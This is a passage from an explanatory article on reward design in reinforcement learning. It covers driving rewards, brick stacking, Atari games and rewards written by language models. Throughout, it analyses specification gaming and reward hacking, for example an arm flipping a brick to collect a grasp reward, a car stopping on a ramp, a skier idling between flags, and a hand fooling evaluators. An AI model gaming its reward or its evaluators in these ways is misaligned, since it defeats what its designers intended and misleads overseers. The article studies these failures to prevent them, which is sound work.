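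Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings and 7 for Think2Drive, another reinforcement learning agent. A rule-based planner that knew which kind of traffic situation was coming scored 73. On nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving data, CaRL scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts to the car, ahead of the other learned planners but slightly behind the best rule-based one.

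The difference between 64 and 22 overstates the effect of the reward, since CaRL also had about 30 times as much data and better training settings. With each reward at its better mini-batch size in the table, the scores are 38 and 34, and five runs of each are too few to establish a difference. There is stronger evidence that Roach's reward failed when the mini-batch grew.

That result concerns one weighted sum and one algorithm, PPO. GT Sophy learned from a weighted sum with a mini-batch of 1,024, though it used a different algorithm. Its main term measures an outcome, progress along the track, whereas Roach's terms reward imitating a rule-based driver. The problem may therefore come more from the terms Roach's designers chose than from adding terms together.

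GIGAFLOW, another driving system, also combines several reward components. Its designers vary the weights at random during training and give them to the policy as an input, so they can choose the trade-off after training. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on nuPlan's reactive traffic, compared with 93.1 for their own best model. GIGAFLOW needed a trillion steps and CaRL a billion, but GIGAFLOW's simulator is fast enough that the two used similar total compute. A reward with several components can evidently scale too, although it requires learning many policies instead of one.

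### What CaRL's reward gives up

In CaRL, the total penalty for a crash depends on how much of the route is left, so it can't be set directly. Ignoring discounting, a car loses 91 points if it crashes after 10 percent of the route, but only 6 if it crashes after 95 percent. Few people would consider a crash near the destination so much less serious. CaRL also gives collisions and red-light violations the same extra penalty of 1, although different values of *T* could rank them.

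The reward also fails Knox and colleagues' preference test. A car that drives properly and crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep *T* small so that an agent still learning is not penalized for starting to drive. This makes sense in a simulator, but the reward would be a poor guide to whether a car is safe enough for real roads.

CaRL's reward also gives the same average score, 50 points, to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues use the same example to criticize progress terms in general, and say they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

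Because all positive reward comes from progress, the agent can't earn any more once it reaches its destination. A nuPlan scene always lasts 15 seconds, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant reward for every step without a major infraction. They also note that their reward may be harder to learn from with algorithms that rely more on step-by-step feedback than PPO does.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

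Even a designer who knows exactly which compromise is right may be unable to obtain it with a weighted sum. Suppose that a car can follow one of three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 for speed and comfort:

| Policy | Speed | Comfort | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

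The balanced policy is a reasonable choice because neither of the others beats it on both goals, but it never has the highest total. If the two weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so either the fast or the gentle policy earns at least 5. Moving the speed weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy directly from gentle to fast.

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on every goal at once. Linear weights can find only the part that bulges outward, which *gTLO* (2022) calls the convex coverage set. If the balanced policy scored 6 on both goals, it would be best for any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. It actually scores 4 on both, which puts it below the straight line between the other two policies, so no speed weight makes it best.

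A car that chose between fast and gentle by tossing a coin before each trip would average 5 on both goals, which is better than the balanced policy scores. But each trip would be either very slow or very uncomfortable. The limit therefore matters when every trip has to be acceptable, or when the policy may not choose at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) demonstrates this limit for policies without randomness and recommends Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. With equal weights and an ideal of 10 on both goals, the largest unweighted shortfall is 10 for the fast and gentle policies and 6 for the balanced one, so the balanced policy wins. Multiplying the two scores also favors the balanced policy, which gets 16 while the other two get 0.

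Such formulas are harder to learn from because they apply to the totals of a whole run. If a car earns 2 for speed and 0 for comfort in one step, then 0 for speed and 2 for comfort in the next, the product of the totals is 4, but the products of the separate steps add up to 0. The value of a step therefore depends on the rest of the run, whereas standard algorithms rely on adding up step rewards. CaRL avoids this problem by multiplying within each step, but as a result it cannot balance totals over a trip.

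*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found Chebyshev scalarization better in one experiment and linear weights better in another. Many weight settings led to policies the search had already found, so trying more weights often wasted computation. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed Chebyshev formula works better than weighted sums on fronts that curve inward, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps.

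A designer who wants to keep the weighted sum can add a term for a feature that distinguishes the desired policy. With equal weights, a bonus of more than 1 for trips that score at least 3 on both goals would make the balanced policy best. Like the Kangaroo code, this bonus contains a condition, and the designer has to know the acceptable minimum.

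## Brick stacking: when the list of concepts is incomplete

Adjusting weights helps only if the reward already has a term for everything that matters. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. While they were designing the reward, the arm learned to turn the first brick upside down instead of lifting it. No choice of weights would have fixed this, because the reward for grasping did not distinguish a flipped brick from a lifted one.

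### The terms of the stacking reward

The arm has six joints and a gripper with three fingers, and the agent sets the speed of all nine at each step. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The environment reward is 1 for every step in which the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on it alone never learned the task, because random movements hardly ever lift a brick and place it on another. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the stages in between:

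| Term | What it measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Distance from the point where the fingertips would meet to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reach | Whether that point is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | Whether the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Approach to the second brick | After the grasp, distance from the first brick to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
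| Stack | Whether the first brick is in its place on the second | 1 |

The agent receives only the amount for the most advanced stage it has reached, so this reward is conditional, like the Kangaroo code. The distance terms use the formula 1 − tanh²(*wd*), where *d* is the distance and *w* sets how quickly the value falls from 1 at zero distance toward 0 as the distance grows. A distance term therefore can't outweigh the later stages, unlike the distance penalty in Pong.

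When rewarded only for grasping and stacking, the agents slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reach term helped them learn this much faster, but they still did not learn to stack. They learned the whole task once the reward included the distance terms. In a test with 1,000 random starts, trained policies stacked the bricks 95.5 percent of the time.

### How the arm earned the grasp reward without grasping

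Popov and colleagues say the flip happened because they had calculated the grasp reward from the "wrong reference point on the brick". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the brick's bottom face.

Suppose the brick is 3.5 cm tall, a number invented for this example. When it stands upright on the table, its bottom face is at a height of 0, and the arm has to lift it 3 cm to earn the reward. When it lies upside down, its bottom face is already at 3.5 cm, so the arm can let go and still earn 0.25 per step. The reward doesn't increase above 3 cm, so lifting the flipped brick higher earns nothing more.

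The reward looked complete because its designers used height as evidence of a grasp. In their table of reward terms, they write that a height of 3 cm is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true of an upright brick on an empty table, which is probably the only case they had considered. The missing concept was the brick's orientation. The designers had this data, because the agent observed the orientation of both bricks, but they did not use it in the reward.

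The two accounts suggest different fixes. If the reference point is the problem, the designers can measure the height of the brick's center, which is 1.75 cm above the table whichever way up the brick lies. But if the brick is 7 cm long and the arm stands it on its end, the center is at 3.5 cm and the arm earns the reward again. Krakovna and colleagues instead say that a full description of the outcome would require the top face of the first brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the second brick. A designer could also add a relation between the hand and the brick, such as contact with the fingers, since grasping involves the hand but the grasp condition refers only to the brick and the table.

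### A trap for the learner

With the published reward amounts, stacking the brick earns more than flipping it. An arm that flips the brick at step 30 earns 0.25 in each of the remaining 120 steps, for a total of 30. An arm that lifts the brick properly at step 30 and stacks it at step 50 earns 5 for the grasp and 100 for the stack, for a total of 105. The agent flipped the brick because it found that behavior first and then had little to guide it to the better one.

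In another early failure with a similar cause, the arm held on to the brick because letting go would have stopped the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. The agent would lose 1.25 in reward over a gap of five steps and a stacked brick would make up for this within two steps, but an agent that has never stacked a brick has experienced only the loss.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyzes a worse case, in which staying at the intermediate goal is the best policy. In its main example, an agent that reaches the final goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Even a small reward for the intermediate goal makes staying there better, because staying gives a higher average reward. The brick task avoids this because the agent can keep the bricks stacked and earn a reward of 1 at every step until the episode ends.

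Popov and colleagues also trained agents without the intermediate terms. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the agent sometimes began with the brick almost in place. Every agent then learned to stack from the environment reward alone, within a million steps. This method has no grasp reward, so a designer can't leave a concept out of it. But someone has to provide the successful attempts, and the stacking condition still has to be right.

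### When an omission can cause unlimited harm

When a reward omits a concept, an agent's behavior can also get worse as it optimizes better. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. In the paper, a state's utility is how good it is by the person's own measure.

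A small example shows the mechanism. Three attributes *a*, *b* and *c* share a budget of 3, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 3. The person's utility is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, which means that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy reward is ln *a* + ln *b*. Suppose that the robot starts with most of the budget in *c* and moves it gradually to the other two:

| *a* and *b* | *c* | Proxy reward | Utility |
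|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 2 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 each | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.366 each | 0.268 | 0.62 | −0.69 |
| 1.45 each | 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 1.495 each | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

At first, the proxy and the utility rise together. But from (1, 1, 1) to (1.45, 1.45, 0.1), the proxy rises from 0 to 0.74 while the utility falls from 0 to −1.56. The last row adds only 0.06 to the proxy but lowers the utility by another 2.24. The proxy can never exceed 0.81, while the utility has no lower limit as *c* approaches zero.

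Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. They make these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up some of a shared limit.
- The proxy also rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
- Any change that goes far enough in one direction makes the state either impossible or worse than any utility level one cares to name. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states above each utility level is compact.)
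- An omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Omissions become harmful when a person needs some of everything, so the last two assumptions matter a great deal. If *c* could not fall below 0.1, utility in the example would fall no lower than −1.56. If utility were *a* + *b* + *c*, moving the budget around would leave it at 3, and the omission would do no harm.

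The theorem doesn't explain the flipped brick, because the arm did not use up the brick's orientation to gain height. The agent that stopped between the flags in Skiing fits the theorem better, because it gave up progress down the slope to stay near them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Moving from (0.2, 0.8, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 2), for example, raises utility from −1.14 to −0.69. The person can do better by also changing the proxy at regular intervals. In each round, the proxy covers the attributes where an extra unit is worth most and least to the person, relative to the resources it uses, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. From the same starting state, the first round trades *c* for *a* and reaches (1.1, 0.8, 1.1), with a utility of −0.03. Later rounds approach the best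 state, (1, 1, 1). But the person must know all the attributes and be able to tell which are running short. The method therefore helps when a reward can't include every concept at once, but not when nobody has thought of the missing one.

### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and limited scope

To see how often such errors matter in practice, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured them by a "true" reward, which they had also written. The proxies contain three kinds of error:

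| Kind of error | Example | Proxies that led to a drop in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concepts | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Limited scope | Speed measured only near the place where cars merge | 1 of 1 |

Wrong concepts did harm more often than wrong weights in this set of proxies, though nine are too few to establish a rate. Wrong weights can still be serious, as with the driving rewards that made constant crashes acceptable.

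In one traffic task, the agent controls a few cars that have to merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the other cars, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all 21 cars to 25 meters per second. If one car stops on the ramp and the other 20 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.6, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive. A reward based on commuting time would have counted their wait.

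In the COVID task, the proxy combines public health and the economic cost of restrictions but leaves out their political cost. The larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were seriously ill, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people would have had to accept strict rules when there were few visible signs of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues expect could cause unrest.

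More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and, in some tasks, also varied training length, action precision and observation quality. With four of the nine proxies, the agents' behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally. In Riverraid, however, larger networks trained on a proxy that rewarded survival and penalized shooting also got higher game scores, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints.

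They also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. One reached 89 percent in a traffic task but only 45 percent in the COVID task, and another reached 88 percent for COVID but 57 percent for the traffic proxy with limited scope.

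Because the researchers left out the concepts on purpose, their experiments show what agents do with an incomplete reward, but not how often designers leave concepts out by accident. The choice of true reward is also open to dispute. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat the expected cost to a poor patient as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, a trade-off many patients would accept.

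### A proxy can be good until the agent optimizes it

In most of these tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even after training had gone wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It is hackable if optimizing it can lead to less true reward than the base policy gets.

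High average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes among ordinary drivers, because speeds are high when traffic flows well. But ordinary drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp forever, so the correlation contains almost no information about that behavior. An expert can easily omit a concept for the same reason, since a reward term for waiting on the ramp seems unnecessary when drivers hardly ever wait there.

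The researchers propose to penalize the agent for leaving familiar situations. They prove the following bound:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

*J* is the normalized return, *R* is the true reward and *R̃* is the proxy. π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy. *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of one of those rewards under the same policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved.

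A simplified example distinguishes only between being stopped on the ramp and everything else, with *r* equal to 0.8. If the base policy spends 1 percent of its time stopped and the new policy spends 2 percent, χ² is about 0.01, and a proxy gain of 0.06 standard deviations guarantees an improvement. If the new policy spends half its time stopped, χ² is about 24, and the same guarantee requires a proxy gain of almost 3 standard deviations.

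Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on five tasks, three of them based on those of Pan and colleagues. For the four tasks that are not about language models, the table gives the median true reward over five training runs:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
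| Proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The proxy alone did far worse than the base policy in every task, while the penalized proxy did better. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalized proxy closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the COVID task, it closed only about 11 percent. The penalty limits how far an agent can exploit the missing concept, but it gives the agent no information about political cost.

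These results also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, out of those the researchers tried. A designer without the true reward couldn't choose the strength as well, and wouldn't know *r* either. The insulin task reverses the roles in Pan and colleagues' study, so the patient's health is now the true reward and the proxy overemphasizes the cost of insulin.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition. It corrects a proxy reward using feedback and proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward is no longer hackable. This guarantees behavior no worse than a reference policy's, but not the best possible behavior.

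Rewards learned from people's preferences have a related problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that people happened to favor in the training data. In its example, the reward seems to predict acceptability well, but optimizing it lowers the share of acceptable answers. This reward includes an extra concept, which the agent exploits much as it would exploit a missing one.

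### Reading the written reward as evidence

An agent could also treat its reward as an incomplete account of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that it should ask which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one for the training environment. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behavior there:

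$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[{w^*}^{\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\right)$$

Here *w̃* is the written weights, *w*\* the true ones and *M̃* the training environment. φ(ξ) lists the total of each concept over a run ξ, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate which true weights are likely, given the written ones.

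The test is a grid world named Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think about it, but lava covers 5 percent of the test map. Since no training run could touch lava, every possible weight for it fits the written reward equally well. The agent therefore keeps all the possibilities it started with for that weight.

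Suppose the agent considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. The direct path crosses one square of lava, and a detour loses 2 points. An agent that takes a written weight of 0 literally goes straight through. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the detour scores −2 and the direct path could score −10. In the experiments, the robot entered lava much less often when it combined inverse reward design with this cautious planning than when it followed the literal reward.

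The method also helped when the agent had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 raw numbers, as long as the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Inference was harder for inverse reward design because the training behavior it used as evidence now depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers. It had to find weights on the raw numbers that matched this behavior and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

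The agent's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will need to ask the designer further questions. They also note that the method can't work well if no combination of the available features approximates the true reward. If Lavaland described each square only by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of these would probably not express a preference for dirt over grass and lava.

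Inverse reward design would not have prevented the flipped brick either. It assumes that the written reward leads to good behavior in training, but the arm flipped the brick during training. An agent using this method would have taken the flip as evidence that the designer wanted flipped bricks. The method is better suited to a concept that has no effect in training but becomes important later.

### Learning the missing concept from a person

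*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that were coded by hand or learned by another method. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) addresses the earlier step of adding a new feature to the list.

In their method, a person corrects the robot while it works. If the known features can explain the correction, the robot adjusts its reward. If they can't, a feature is probably missing, and the robot asks the person to demonstrate it. The person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. The robot learns a function whose value falls along this path and adds that function to the reward as a new feature.

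A person could start with the brick upright in the gripper and slowly turn it over. Each position should then score higher for "upright" than every later one, so a path of ten positions gives 45 comparisons. A demonstration of the whole stacking task would also show an upright brick, but the robot would have to work out that the brick's orientation mattered as well as its path, speed and height.

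In experiments with a real robot arm and in a simulated user study, this approach needed less human input than a method that learns the whole reward from demonstrations, and its rewards worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of the work, reports that participants could teach good features and found the procedure intuitive.

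The robot can detect that a concept is missing only if a person sees something wrong and intervenes. A user is likely to intervene when the robot turns a brick over in front of them, but much less likely to when the harm builds up slowly or affects someone else, as with the political damage from restrictions. When the robot learns from demonstrations instead of corrections, the person must first teach it each feature separately, and so must already know which features it needs.

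### What a reviewer can find by reading the terms

A reviewer can read the terms of an expert-written reward before anyone trains an agent. Popov and colleagues' reward shows what a reviewer can and can't learn from doing so.

The table of terms includes a reward for bringing the first brick close to its place on the second. The printed formula for the full reward instead uses the distance between the first brick and the fingertips, which would reward the arm for keeping the brick in its hand. This is probably a misprint, and a careful reader can find it by comparing the formula with the table's description of the term.

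An omission is harder to find because nothing in the written reward contradicts it. The stacking condition checks whether the center of the first brick is inside a small box above the second, but not which way up the first brick is. Depending on the size of the box, an upside-down brick resting on the second might count as stacked. The researchers had already seen the arm flip a brick, yet their published reward has no term for the first brick's orientation. The trained policies stacked reliably, so the omission may not have mattered.

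Reviewers can look for such gaps by asking which unwanted states would satisfy each condition. For the grasp term, they might think of a brick that is upside down, standing on its end or leaning against the other brick. They can also compare the quantities the agent observes with those the reward uses. In the brick task, the agent observes orientation, but the reward does not use it. This comparison would not have revealed the political cost of restrictions if the simulation had no quantity for it. Designers can ask a language model to suggest more concepts, but they still have to judge which ones matter.

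Even short rewards are hard to judge by reading. The practitioners who compared rewards for Hungry Thirsty often picked the worse one when given only the rewards, even though each had only four numbers and covered every situation that affected the task.

Watching the agent helps, but it can also mislead. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. Evaluators would have caught this if they could have read the distance between the hand and the object. The same measurement could have revealed the flipped brick. If the hand moved away after the flip, the record would list the brick as grasped while the fingertips were far from it. A reviewer could notice this without having thought of orientation, as long as the record included both the brick's height and its distance from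 the hand.

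## Freeway and other games: when a language model writes the terms

A language model can suggest concepts that a designer has missed, and it can also write the relations, reward terms and weights from a description of the task. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tried this in *OCALM* on four Atari games, using OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo. Two of the researchers had also worked on SCoBots.

### From a game description to reward code

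OCALM stands for Object-Centric Assessment with Language Models. Its prompts begin with a few sentences about the game, adapted from public documentation, and the Python classes that define the game's objects. These classes list the properties the model can use, such as an object's position, previous position, size and color. Kaufmann and colleagues left out the objects that display the score to test whether the method works when no reward is available.

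The model then gets three requests. The first is for functions for understanding game events, such as two objects colliding. The second is for a reward function that takes the list of objects and returns a number, and the model may use its earlier functions to write it. The third is to adjust the rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

An agent then trains on this reward with PPO. It sees only screen images, so the object list is used only to calculate the reward. The written reward replaces the environment reward, whereas SCoBots add the two. If the language model makes a mistake, an OCALM agent therefore has no environment reward, such as the rescue bonus in Kangaroo, to fall back on.

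### The Freeway code

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up the screen across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. The model wrote five relation functions for this game and used three of them in the reward:

| Relation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The chicken's *y* position is 0 or less, meaning it has reached the top | +1 |
| Fraction of the screen crossed, (160 − *y*)/160 | 0.1 times the fraction |
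| The chicken overlaps a car | −1, at most once per step |

The code adds these up and limits the sum to between −1 and 1. A chicken halfway up the screen earns 0.05 per step, or −0.95 if a car is hitting it. At the top, the sum is 1.1, which the code reduces to 1.

The progress term has the same weakness as the first Skiing reward, because it rewards the chicken at every step for being far up the screen, not for getting there. If a crossing takes 60 steps, the chicken earns about 3 for progress on the way and 1 at the top, after which the game puts it back at the bottom. A chicken that waits just below the top earns almost 6 in those 60 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kaufmann and colleagues used, climbing once and waiting just below the top is worth about 7.5 from the start, while crossing repeatedly is worth about 5.6.

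The trained agents kept crossing anyway, about 32 times per game. Perhaps the cars in the top lane made waiting a bad strategy, or the agents learned to go up and never discovered that stopping would earn more reward. Rewarding the change in an agent's progress would have removed the incentive to stop.

The human-written game description gives the height of the screen as 160. Atari screens in this simulator are 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so whoever wrote the description may have confused width with height. If so, a chicken at *y* = 180 is counted as having crossed a negative fraction of the screen and loses 0.0125 per step. This does little harm here because moving up still increases the reward, but the language model had no way to detect the mistake.

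### Scores with and without relations

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a version without the request for relation functions, in which the model wrote the reward directly. They trained three agents on each reward for 10 million frames and measured all of them by the game's own score:

| Game | Environment reward | OCALM with relations | OCALM without relations | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
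| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.35 | 0 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

The Freeway result is impressive for an agent that never saw the score. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, the agents scored 59 percent as much as those trained on the environment reward. Both scored far below the human, with human-normalized scores of 3 and 5. In Skiing, all three kinds of agent did worse than random play.

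The zero in Freeway comes from faulty code. Freeway has two chickens, and Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the reward written without relations fails to identify the one the player controls. The code then returns 0 at every step, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The reason for the failure is hard to see in the printed code, which looks for a chicken in the left half of the screen, where the player's chicken is.

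The printed code has a second fault that would explain the zero. It is meant to reward upward movement, but *y* decreases as the chicken climbs, so the signs appear to be reversed. Each pixel climbed lowers the reward by 3/160, so a crossing of 160 pixels lowers it by 3, while the bonus at the top is only 0.5. Even if the code counted the jump back to the start as a descent worth 1, crossing the road would earn a total of −1.5, so the best policy would be to stay on the curb. The printed SCoBots formulas for Pong and Skiing have similar sign errors.

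The Pong result is doubtful because the paper's text and table disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the agents trained with and without relations performed equivalently in Pong, and that OCALM did not match the agents trained on the environment reward. Neither statement fits the table's scores of 16.4, −15.8 and 17.5. Both would be correct if the first score were −16.4, so the table may be missing a minus sign.

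The code could explain a low score in Pong. The reward with relations gives 1 for winning a point and 0.1 whenever the ball touches either player's paddle. A rally with 20 contacts therefore earns 2, twice as much as winning the point, so an agent that can keep the ball in play has little incentive to win. The reward written without relations is closer to the rules of the game, because it depends only on whether the ball has passed a paddle.

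If the Pong score is wrong, only Freeway and Seaquest support asking about relations first. The comparison also uses just one piece of code per approach in each game. The three agents per game show how much training varies, but they all used the same reward, and a second attempt without relations might have produced working code for Freeway. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to find out how relations affect the failure rate.

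They mention another possible cause: the version without relations also skipped the request to rescale the rewards. This may matter less than it seems, because that version's printed rewards for Freeway and Pong already limit the total to the range from −1 to 1, and its reward for Seaquest uses values of at most 0.1.

### The skier between the flags again

The Skiing reward with relations gives −1 for hitting a tree or flag, up to −0.2 for coming close to an obstacle, and 0.5 for passing through a gate. The code counts a gate as passed when two flags are at the same height and the skier is horizontally between them, but it doesn't check whether the skier has reached them. A skier who is lined up with a gate farther down the slope therefore earns 0.5 at every step, and can keep earning it by stopping.

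With a discount factor of 0.99, standing between the flags forever is worth 50, while a run in which the skier is lined up with a gate half of the time and finishes after 400 steps is worth about 25. The best policy is therefore to stop between the flags, as it was with the first reward that Delfosse and colleagues wrote by hand. Neither reward has a term that rewards going downhill.

For Skiing, Kaufmann and colleagues report only scores, so we can't be certain that their agents stopped. But the score of −28,578 is close to the −30,000 of the agents trained without relations, and −30,000 looks like the score of a run that never finishes. The reward for those agents has the same gap in its gate check.

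The human-written description of the game partly explains the omission. In it, the aim is to ski between the pairs of flags, and a fall loses time, but there is no mention of finishing quickly, or of finishing at all. A person would assume that a ski run ends at the bottom. The language model presumably has this information too, but it didn't write a reward term for it.

The weights can also be wrong. In Seaquest, the submarine runs out of oxygen unless it surfaces. The reward subtracts 0.15 for each step with oxygen at 10 or below, but only 0.1 for a collision with an enemy. If a new submarine starts with a full tank, an agent that is short of oxygen can get a higher reward by crashing than by taking two or three steps to reach the surface. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the language model may not know how often events occur, which a designer needs to know to set the weights.

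### Eureka: testing and rewriting the reward

OCALM gives the language model one attempt at writing the reward. The earlier *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has the model revise its reward code using the results of training agents on it. Eureka gives GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulation and a description of the task, and asks for 16 different reward functions. It trains an agent on each one that runs, then shows GPT-4 the best one with a summary of how training went and asks for 16 improved versions.

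The summary lists the value of every reward term at several points during training. If a term hardly changes, which the final score alone would not show, the model may rescale or replace it. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so Eureka wrote up to 400 rewards per task. Revising rewards helped more than writing additional first attempts, since two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than one round of 32.

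The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent probably includes ties, because the detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 on the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83 percent. However, all agents were trained with settings tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

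To choose the best reward, Eureka needs a separate measure of success, such as whether a robot hand has turned a cup. It would have discarded the faulty Freeway reward in the first round, because an agent with a score of 0 would have ranked last. But OCALM is intended for tasks without such a measure, and someone would have to write one correctly. For example, if fighting earns more points than climbing in Kangaroo, and Eureka used the game's score as its measure, it would select the rewards that train agents to fight best.

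A success measure also gives little information about why an agent failed. *RDA* (2026) criticizes methods like Eureka because they can't distinguish failures with similar scores. In Skiing, for example, an agent that stops between the flags and one that gets stuck at the edge of the slope might both score −30,000. The values of the separate reward terms would tell these two agents apart, since only the first would be collecting the gate reward. But they would not help in brick stacking, where an arm that flips the brick and one that lifts it can earn the same grasp reward.

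Several recent methods try to make revision better informed or reduce the computation it requires. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes using training diagnostics to revise rewards. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that Eureka wastes rounds because it cannot handle uncertainty about individual parts of a reward. Extra rounds add computation because each candidate reward requires training an agent.

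### Rewards from game manuals

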